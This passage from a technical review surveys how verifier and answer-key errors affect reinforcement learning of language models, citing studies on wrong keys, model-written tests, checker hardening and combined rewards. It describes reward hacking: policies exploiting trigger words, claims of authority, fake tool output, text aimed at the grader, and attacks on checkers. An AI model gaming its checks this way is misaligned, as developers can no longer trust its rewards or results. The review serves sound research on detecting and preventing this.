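When the answer key is wrong, an accurate comparison can reward a wrong response. In the earlier example, the prompt was 17 × 24 and the four responses were 408, 398, 418 and 308. If the key says 398, the wrong response B gets an advantage of +1.73 and the correct response A gets −0.58. If the key says 7, no response matches it and the update changes nothing. The most harmful wrong keys are therefore the ones that match answers the policy is likely to give, and a model that writes answer keys will tend to make the same mistakes as a similar model that answers the questions.

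In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as keys. Earlier studies had concluded that policies learn nearly as well from such keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the "wrong" keys in one of those studies were actually right and removed them, leaving 12,769 problems.

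When 10% of the answer keys were wrong, accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than when all were correct. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys and reached 9.8 points when all were wrong. The policy then did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

This was not visible in the measured reward, which was on average 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because the policy already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys. Its responses became shorter and less varied, and it solved fewer problems than before training when given several attempts at each. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which the policy is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make and stops exploring alternatives.

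With half the answer keys wrong, five modified training algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO. One of them corrects rewards for a known error rate, as Cai and colleagues had proposed, and it didn't help even when given the true rate. The correction assumes that errors affect correct responses at random, but a wrong key penalises every correct response to the same question.

Mistakes by people have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a collection of database queries, and policies trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher.

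*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It also used the model's own most frequent wrong answers as keys, but in most settings performance with up to 30% wrong keys stayed close to performance with correct ones. Qwen models tolerated as much as 70% on mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, degraded at 50%. Part of the conflict is in the wording, since a loss of one or two points can be described as "close" or as measurable damage. But a tolerance of 70% is hard to reconcile with a loss that grows steadily from the first 10%. The studies used different models and datasets, and the sharp differences within the 2026 study suggest that neither result applies everywhere.

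### Letting a majority vote set the key

A developer who has no answer key can have the policy answer each question many times and use its most common answer as the key. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 37% of these keys were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

Both figures can be true because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose the policy answers a hard question 16 times and is wrong every time. Two responses give 398, and the other 14 each give a different number. The key becomes 398, so the checker wrongly rewards two responses and correctly gives the other 14 no reward, which makes 88% of the rewards correct. But the update makes only the two rewarded responses more likely, so the share of correct rewards is a poor measure of what the policy learns from that question.

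The method can work well in short runs on small sets of problems. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 12.9 to 40.2. Longer runs on large collections went badly. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, and in another, the policy's accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%. The measured reward kept rising in both. The reward is highest when all the responses agree, so the policy can maximize it by giving the same wrong answer every time.

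Average scores can hide the loss of problems a model could once solve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although the share solved on the first attempt stayed flat or rose.

A little outside evidence helps a lot here. When a system rewarded the majority answer only if Lean accepted a proof of it, one model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with true answer keys. Using correct labels for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately rather than at random.

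### Running a known solution

The simplest way to test a model-written checker is to run it on a solution known to be correct. If the checker rejects the solution, the checker is wrong. This test finds every checker that rejects everything, and it would have found the error in the library checker if the solution had come from a calendar.

Many tests written by models are faulty. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about half of the generated tests failed, probably because the model had written the wrong expected results. *REAgent* (2026) applied a stricter standard, requiring each test to reproduce the original bug and pass after the reference repair. Only 12.97% of tests from a plain prompt met this standard. With the paper's method, which revises the tests over several rounds, the average was between 23% and 46%.

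*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* shows that this check is necessary but not enough. A model wrote tests to close loopholes in weak test suites, and a program ran 111 of them on the reference patch. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 failed, which is the 61.9% defect rate that Gupta and Joshi cite.

To work, a test must accept the reference patch and reject the exploit. A language model judged whether each test would block its exploit, and running the code could settle 61 of the cases where the model said yes. Of those 61 tests, 31 worked, 14 rejected the reference patch, and 16 accepted both the reference patch and the exploit.

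Gupta and Joshi report that the full procedure repaired 9 of 11 tasks, but the audit gives a much lower figure. Three of the 11 tasks had no real loophole. For the other eight, the procedure reported five repairs, but running the code confirmed only two. The failure was partly due to a clerical error in which a later run overwrote a results file, so 19 of the 20 exploits that the model wrote tests against were not the confirmed ones. The two confirmed repairs are therefore weak evidence of how well the method could work.

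### Testing other valid solutions

Testing a checker with a single known solution can't show whether it accepts only that solution. Yin and colleagues propose tracing each of the checker's conditions to the instruction or the rules of the environment, then testing the checker with a solution that varies something the task permits. For the Django checker, that would mean testing it with a valid repair in one of the forbidden files. They also recommend saving some runs to test the final version. They haven't tested either proposal.

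In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), a model writes a small set of Python checks, and the system runs them on another model's outputs that are already labelled correct or incorrect. The first model then sees examples that the checks got wrong and revises the checks, for 20 rounds in all.

Revising GPT-5.4's checks against labelled outputs raised their F1 score on function-calling tasks from 30.1 to 85.1. The researchers seem to have computed these scores on the same outputs that guided the revisions, so the scores are probably too high. Those outputs came from GPT-4.1. On outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the revised checks scored 49.7, the same as the first versions. On programming problems, the improvement did carry over, with the score rising from 43.9 to 78.7. A developer who uses such checks as a reward would need fresh labels as the policy changes, as with a calibrated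 judge.

### Attacking the checker before the policy does

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for false positives. The system first moves the checker into a separate environment and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. This stops the agent from editing the tests or the software they use.

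A model then reads the checker's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if a review finds that it preserves the task's real requirements, if known legitimate solutions still pass, and if a model can still solve the task without hints. Then the attacks start again on the repaired checker.

The team used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line. It then had stronger models attack the results. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5, in per cent:

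| State of the checker | Tasks solved honestly | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| In a separate environment | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Also repaired once, with validation | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Also repaired once, without validation | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |
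| Also repaired over many rounds, with validation | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separation alone stopped most attacks by an agent that couldn't read the code. The repair that wasn't validated against the known solutions blocked more attacks than the validated single repair, but honest success fell by 11 points from the separated version because the checker had become too strict. Repeated attacks and repairs did better on both measures.

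Even after hardening, an attacker with access to the code succeeded in 63% of attempts. A policy in training doesn't normally see the code, but it makes far more than the three attempts per task that the team used to confirm a loophole was closed. A language model decided which successes counted as attacks, so these rates depend partly on its judgement.

### Checking that the tests match the instructions

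*The Verification Horizon* describes a judge from the Qwen team that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests, then checks whether the tests and the instruction describe the same task. None of the repairs above checks this directly.

The version of the judge with the best F1 score for this question had 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, about a quarter of its approvals were mistakes. The percentages would fit a human-labelled set in which the judge correctly approved 41 of 47 well-matched tasks and wrongly approved 13 others. On whether the instruction was clear, it had 100% precision and 83.1% recall.

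Giving the judge worked examples raised its precision on matching from 73.5% to 78.7%. Adding the reference patch then raised recall from 78.7% to 87.2% but lowered precision to 75.9%. For filtering training tasks, precision is arguably more important than recall, because a mismatched task that gets through gives wrong rewards, while discarding a good task only reduces the amount of data.

Despite its mistakes, the filter was useful. The team found many more faulty tasks among those a policy never solved than among those it solved often, so some tasks that look hard are actually broken. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

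## How reward errors change what a policy learns

Suppose two checkers each accept 5 of every 100 wrong responses and reject 12 of every 100 correct ones. The first errs at random, while the second accepts a wrong response whenever it contains a certain phrase, which 5 in 100 wrong responses currently do. Both have a J of 0.83, but they will train different policies. A policy trained with the second checker can learn to use the phrase to get more of its wrong responses accepted, whereas random errors give it no pattern to exploit.

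### Random errors

Rad and colleagues worked out what happens when errors are random, meaning that every wrong response has the same chance of earning the reward, whatever it contains. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. Under GRPO, *p* changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the step size, J is how much more reward a correct response earns on average than a wrong one, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO divides by σ, so J / σ is the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because training compares correct responses with wrong ones, so it needs some of each. The other appears because a given change in the policy's parameters moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

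If half the responses are wrong and the checker is perfect, σ is 0.5 and *p* falls at a rate of 0.125η. With the checker above that errs at random, 46.5% of responses earn the reward, σ is 0.499, and the rate is 0.104η, about 17% slower. If 99% of responses are wrong, *p* falls at a rate of only 0.001η, even with a perfect checker.

Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

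- If J is above 0, *p* falls towards 0 and the policy learns.
- If J is 0, there is no systematic change, and *p* only drifts by chance.
- If J is below 0, *p* rises towards 1 and the policy gets worse.

The model predicts that noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. A J of 0.5 should roughly double the number of steps needed.

Besides randomness, this result assumes that each prompt can be treated separately, steps are small, averages are over large groups, and the policy already answers the prompt correctly some of the time. It also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the reference model. If the penalty is strong, the total improvement is roughly proportional to J, so noise lowers the final accuracy too.

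To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
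| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The three regimes appear where the formula puts them. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up.

### Why false positives cost more at equal J

Of the two rows with a J of 0.3, the setting that makes only false negatives did better by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict faster progress in the setting without false negatives, which did worse.

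The σ in the main equation explains this better. Suppose 90% of responses are wrong. The verifier that makes only false negatives then rewards 3% of responses, so σ is 0.17 and J / σ is 1.76. The verifier that makes only false positives rewards 73%, so σ is 0.44 and J / σ is 0.68. GRPO divides by σ, so rare rewards count for more. In this calculation, the policy learns 2.6 times as fast from the verifier that makes only false negatives, but with groups of eight, as in the experiment, the ratio is only about 1.3.

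The ratio reverses when only 10% of responses are wrong, so false positives may do more harm than false negatives mainly when a policy still fails most of the time. Later results in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) partly fit this explanation. The paper reports training two models on arithmetic with J at 0.5. Random false positives lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy slightly more than random false negatives did (to 82.2%, against 84.1%). For OLMo3-7B, which exceeds 90% accuracy with clean rewards, false negatives lowered accuracy more (to 80.0%, against 87.4% with false positives).

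Other experiments depart further from the theoretical model. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards of 40% of questions (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. That agrees with the theoretical model. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped (J = 0.4), when the theoretical model predicts slower learning.

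How the flips are distributed also matters. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues (2026), flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of clean training, while flipping just 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that in many groups, all the responses earn the same reward. If all eight responses in a group are correct and every reward flips, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage is still zero. If only one reward flips, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65.

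### Errors that the policy can trigger

The fuller version of Rad and colleagues' model includes several kinds of wrong response. When J is positive, wrong responses become rarer. They also spread evenly across the kinds, because the model assumes that each kind has the same chance of earning the reward. An *exploitable error* breaks that assumption. It is a false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

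Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by planting them in a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run had 500 steps of 256 responses, in groups of four. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions, in per cent:

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
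| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Refuses correct responses that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the key | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing a certain word linked to program code | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them by changing its formatting. An extreme version rejected every correct response written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

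With the 10% tolerance, training plateaued. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong response, so all the rewards in a group were equal and every advantage was zero. This stopped the policy from learning but did not push it to unlearn the arithmetic it could already do.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the policies associated them with different behavior. After the polite opening, the policies mostly went on to do the sum. After the word linked to code, they wrote a program and made up its output without running it. The reward depended only on the word, so these invented tool results did not deceive a judge.

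### Measuring whether a trigger helps or harms

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They calculate each response's advantage using correct rewards, then average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger. In the earlier example of four responses to 17 × 24, the correct response had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. A trigger found in the correct response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of +0.58, and a trigger found only in wrong responses has one of −0.58.

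They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time planting a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show how the starting frequency and the conditional advantage combine:

| What the phrase does | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct responses at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes adding a number | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
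| Announces a check of the work | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Repeats part of the instruction | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last policy copied its instructions repeatedly and never answered. The phrase announcing a check had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared during training. The model of Rad and colleagues may explain why frequency matters so much. When several kinds of response earn the same reward, the most common tends to crowd out the others, and a trigger that always works earns as much reward as a correct answer.

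A trigger that works only some of the time disrupts training much less. When the code-related word earned the reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training was close to normal. This is probably because a response with the 50% trigger earns 0.5 on average, which is above the group average while most honest attempts fail. Once the group average passes 0.5, the trigger has a negative advantage.

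The same error can also harm one policy and not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, never wrote the code-related word, so it trained as if the checker were perfect. But most of the numerical tolerances that only stalled the other two models made this one collapse.

One comparison shows that fewer errors can do more damage. The team halved the range of accepted answers, so that the checker tolerated answers that were too high but not too low, or the reverse. This checker accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the original, yet it trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. A one-sided tolerance teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate, which a symmetric tolerance gives it no reason to do.

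These errors were planted in one simple task. The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But real verifiers have many errors at once, and nobody knows in advance what triggers them.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict exploitation before training, using real errors. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems, and a model-based verifier compared each answer with the answer key. They tested seven such verifiers on 14 classes of response that contain no solution, including stray symbols, bare claims of correctness, and text that imitates instructions to the grader.

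Their prediction comes from a quantity they call *exposure*, the number of rewarded responses of one class to expect in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses in the class × false positive rate for the class

In one run, the policy generated 256 responses per step. About 2.13% of them claimed authority for the answer without solving the problem, and the verifier accepted 61% of these. Another 0.59% offered an empty explanation of why the answer was correct, and the verifier accepted 90% of those.

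- Claims of authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded responses per step
- Empty explanations: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewarded responses per step

The explanations are more likely to make the verifier err, but the claims of authority have more than twice the exposure. The policy began exploiting the claims at step 60, within the predicted range of steps 44 to 153, and never exploited the explanations.

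Policies exploited a class of responses in 12 of the 36 main runs. The class exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. Exposure also correctly predicted the first class exploited in all six further runs that the team designed so that exposure and one of the other two measures would predict different classes. When the team used a rule to block one class, exposure correctly predicted which class the policy would exploit first in three of four runs.

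Greater accuracy did not always make a verifier harder to exploit. Fine-tuning one verifier raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. The vulnerable verifiers accepted about 20% of responses to these problems, which gave a rewarded response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted almost two-thirds of responses, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. A class of response becomes more common only if the verifier accepts it more often than the average response in its group. This probably also explains the one failed prediction, because the verifier accepted the expected class only slightly more often than the policy's responses in general (30% compared with 26%).

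Exposure predicts only the first loophole the policy exploits. In six runs, the policy later exploited another class that the verifier accepted more often. The method also covers only classes that someone has thought to test, and the evidence comes from one small policy.

The biggest limitation is that Lyu and colleagues had to seed the policy with the loopholes by fine-tuning it on examples that included them. Without seeding, the policy produced one of the 14 loophole classes in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

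Such rare behaviour may still matter in longer runs. At that frequency, a run as long as DeepSeek-R1's training, with 10,400 steps of 512 responses, would contain about 580 such responses. That is within the range of 234 to 804 rewards that the winning class had collected in the main runs before the policy exploited it. The comparison assumes that the verifier accepts all 580 responses and that rewards spread over thousands of steps add up like rewards close together, which nobody has shown.

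### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some false positives persist through training without getting worse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps each.

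The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. When both sets of policies were scored on new tasks with the larger test suite, those trained on the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained on the weak tests. The upper limit of the 95% interval for this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Only about half of the rewarded false positives were programs with real bugs.

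The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. Its false positive rate was at its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow, even in a follow-up twice as long. The untrained model made the same mistakes. In the largest group of errors, 55 wrong programs were all different, with no sign of a common trick.

That last finding probably explains the contrast with the planted trigger words. One word earned the reward on every arithmetic problem, so each success made the next more likely, but a buggy program that passes three tests for one task is useless on another. The weak tests also still rewarded correct programs, whereas a wrong answer key penalises correct answers.

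Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards in training. It predicts where false rewards will appear, but not whether they will do any damage.

Two other small models gave similar results on the main measurements. All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger policy might find a single method that works against many weak test suites. The C compiler that looked up its answers in a table used such a method.

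### What the reward alone can't reveal

In Zhang's experiment, the extra tests revealed the false rewards. Without such outside information, a developer sees only the responses and their rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* examines what anyone can infer from these, assuming a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones.

The measured reward is then the share of responses accepted, whether right or wrong. If this share rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, the policy goes from being correct 54% of the time (0.60 × 0.90) to 48% of the time (0.80 × 0.60). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that reward hacking occurs when the loss from the growing share of accepted responses that are wrong outweighs the gain from greater acceptance.

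The share of a policy's responses that are wrong but rewarded can grow for two reasons. First, rewarding these responses makes the policy produce them more often, and this effect strengthens as they become more common. Second, updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones may also favour rewarded wrong responses, if these have features in common with the correct ones. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction, and can be strong enough to reduce the share.

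The paper's limits on monitoring all rest on one argument. Take two accepted responses, A and B, and imagine two worlds. In one, A is correct and B is an error, and in the other it is the reverse. The verifier accepts both responses in both worlds, so the training run goes the same way and leaves the same record. Besides the limit on detection described earlier, two conclusions follow:

- Even a monitor that knows there are errors can't be sure of labelling any particular accepted response correctly.
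- No adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to make errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because an adjustment against B does harm in the world where B is correct.

The last point covers the KL penalty, which can slow reward hacking but can't select against it.

These results concern guarantees that must hold under every definition of correctness consistent with the verifier's verdicts. In practice, people usually have more information than the verdicts alone. For example, someone who reads a few responses and finds the instructions copied out repeatedly has information that isn't in the rewards.

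The paper proposes auditing some accepted responses, labeling them correctly, and using the labels to adjust the updates. If the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's rewards, it reduces accepted errors and increases correct responses at the current policy.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, using the perfect checker for only some of the training steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to prevent most of the loss from errors that caused a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and also learned to do the arithmetic, so it satisfied both checkers.

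### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, the training algorithm can allow for it. Cai and colleagues derived two such corrections. The *backward correction* replaces each reward with an estimate of the true one:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

For a checker with a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.12, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.12) = 1.145 for an accepted response and −0.05 / 0.83 = −0.060 for a rejected one. Correct responses then receive an average reward of 0.88 × 1.145 − 0.12 × 0.060 = 1, and wrong ones an average of 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

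Applying this correction to the rewards has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it exactly. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantage. Dividing by a small J also magnifies random variation. With error rates of 0.5 and 0.4, J is 0.1, and every response counts as either +5 or −5.

The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate. Each accepted response gets a weight equal to that rate (here +0.12), and each refused response gets that rate minus 1 (here −0.88). The average weight of correct responses is 0.88 × 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.88 = 0, so they add nothing to the expected update. Wrong responses average −0.83 and become less likely. The expected update points in the same direction as with perfect rewards but is J times as large. To estimate the false negative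 rate during training, the method sends a random sample of refused responses to a small model-based verifier and counts how many it accepts.

Cai and colleagues report that, on mathematics, both corrections performed nearly as well as training without noise, and that the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent. Egashira and colleagues regard the benefit as equivalent to changing the learning rate, which makes sense for random errors because they mostly shrink the useful update.

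Neither correction can fix an exploitable error, because each gives every accepted response the same value. Suppose the checker always accepts a wrong response that contains a trigger phrase. Under the forward correction, that response gets +0.12 every time, while a correct response, which the checker sometimes rejects, averages 0, so the corrected update still favours the trigger.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the update remains biased when errors depend on a response's content, and report that the corrections still helped in tests with some such errors. But a policy that learns a trigger also changes the error rates. If the share of wrong responses containing the trigger phrase rises from 5% to 90%, the false positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.90. With 12% of correct responses still refused, J falls from 0.83 to −0.02, where the corrections no longer apply. The forward correction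 would not account for this change, because it estimates only the false negative rate, which has not changed.

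## Combining checked and learned rewards

A learned score gives each response its own number, so it might separate a legitimate answer from one that exploited a flaw in the checker, which corrections for known error rates cannot do. It can also rank responses when the checker rejects all of them. But the learned score also has errors, and the harm they do depends on how the designer combines the score with the checker's verdict.

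Suppose a policy again writes four responses to 17 × 24. Response A correctly gives 408 in one curt line, and a preference model scores it 0.9. Response B gives 398 after a long, friendly explanation and scores 2.4. Response C gives 418 and scores 1.2, and response D gives 308 and scores 0.4. In the table, *c* is the checker's verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and *s* is the learned score. The advantages come from the GRPO formula, applied to all four responses.

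| Rule | Formula | Reward for A (right) | Reward for B (wrong) | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | c | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Learned score alone | s | 0.9 | 2.4 | −0.44 | +1.60 |
| Weighted sum | s + c | 1.9 | 2.4 | +0.56 | +1.23 |
| Gate | c × s | 0.9 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Learned score within bands | 1 ± 0.05 if right, 0 ± 0.05 if wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 | +1.73 | −0.45 |
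| Appeal | 1 if c = 1, otherwise a model's verdict | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Separate axes | advantage from c + advantage from s | 1 and 0.9 | 0 and 2.4 | +1.29 | +1.02 |
| Veto | s + c, or −3 if an audit fails | 1.9 | −3 | +0.94 | −1.66 |

The appeal row assumes the model upholds the rejection of 398, and the veto row assumes B broke a rule that a separate audit enforces.

### Weighted sums

A sum adds a bonus *w* for correctness to the learned score:

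reward = s + w × c

When *w* is 1, the wrong response B scores 2.4 and the correct response A scores 1.9. *w* must exceed 1.5 to rank A above B. To rank every correct response above every wrong one, *w* must exceed the range of the learned score, because a correct response could have the lowest learned score and a wrong one the highest.

A preference model's scores have no fixed range, and training a policy on them can raise them far above their initial level. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on the scores of AceMath-7B-RM alone, using problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. A correctness bonus of 10 might be large enough at the start of such a run, but later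 a wrong response scoring 30 would still get more reward than a correct one scoring 5.

GRPO can still reinforce an incorrect response when the correct ones rank first. When *w* is 2.1, the four rewards are 3.0, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. A now comes first, but B, which is incorrect, is still above the average of 1.75, so training makes it more likely. B falls below the average only when *w* exceeds 4.7.

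RewardAgent, the system that routes responses to factuality and constraint checks, uses a weighted sum:

reward = λ × (preference score) + Σ wᵢ × (score from check i)

Peng and colleagues set λ and every *w* to 1. Each check returns a score between 0 and 1, so a response that passes a check gains at most 1 over a response that fails it. These weights protect correctness if the preference scores typically differ by much less than 1, but not if they differ by several points. The factuality score also comes from a language model, so part of the checked reward is a model's judgment rather than a program's verdict.

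The team used RewardAgent to pick the best of 32 responses and to choose preferred responses for a method that trains on fixed pairs. In reinforcement learning, a policy keeps adjusting its responses to the reward. Neither of these uses allows that, so the good results don't show that the summed reward would still work in reinforcement learning.

A learned reward is easier to weight against a checked one when its score is bounded. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports with search tools, a judge gives each item of a weighted rubric 0, 0.5 or 1. A designer can use the item weights to calculate the largest possible difference between two reports' scores, then set a correctness bonus above it.

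*CLR-voyance* (2026) limits its rubric score for hospital treatment decisions to the range 0 to 1, then adds rewards for format and tags with equal weights. The format reward is worth 1, so a well-formatted answer that meets no rubric items earns as much from these two terms as a perfect answer in the wrong format. This matters less once the policy always uses the format, because a bonus that every response receives cancels in GRPO. The medical content still depends on the judge, because the program checks only the format.

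### Gates

A gate multiplies the learned score by the checker's score, so B gets 0 × 2.4 = 0 and A gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. A wrong response gets no reward if the checker rejects it, however persuasive it is.

The product works only if the learned score is positive. Subtracting 1.5 from all of a preference model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, but A would then get −0.6 and B would still get 0, so the wrong answer would get the higher reward. Passing the score through 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) before multiplying solves this by keeping every value between 0 and 1. A then gets 0.71 with the original scores or 0.35 with the shifted ones, while B gets 0 in both cases.

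A gate can also make a checker's mistake worse by letting a wrong response score higher than a correct one. Suppose the checker accepts any response that contains the right number, and B mentions 408 before concluding that the answer is 398. Both responses pass, but B gets 0.92 and A gets 0.71, whereas they would have tied with the checker alone. A correct response that the checker rejects, such as "four hundred and eight", gets 0 whatever its learned score.

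*CLR-voyance* sums its rewards, but sets the rubric score to 0 if the reasoning or answer is empty or the response merely repeats itself. This gate stops the judge from rewarding blank or repetitive text, but it doesn't catch fluent medical errors.

### Keeping the learned score within bands

A gate discards the learned scores of rejected responses. Tao and colleagues wanted to keep them because checkers reject many correct answers. They tested several verifiers on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, 250 problems chosen partly because their answers are hard to match. The table adds J to their results:

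| Verifier | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| `math_reward`, a strict checker | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify library, used directly | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| `math_verify`, from the verl training library | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| General-verifier, model-based | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
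| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The best checker has the highest J even on these problems, but it rejects almost a third of the correct responses. AceMath accepts most of the correct responses but also many wrong ones. Its false positive rates here are far above the 2.0% measured on artificially corrupted answers. The higher rates are probably closer to what a policy would encounter, because language models wrote all the responses here.

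In the final version of the paper, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) combine the two signals in HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). Its first part, *stratified normalisation*, has three steps:

1. Divide the responses to a prompt into those the checker accepts and those it rejects.
2. Within each set, rescale the learned scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest almost 1. Call the result *u*.
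3. Convert *u* into a reward within a narrow band around the checker's verdict.

u = (s − lowest s in the set) / (highest s − lowest s + ε)

reward = −α + 2α × u if the checker rejects the response

reward = (1 − β) + 2β × u if the checker accepts it

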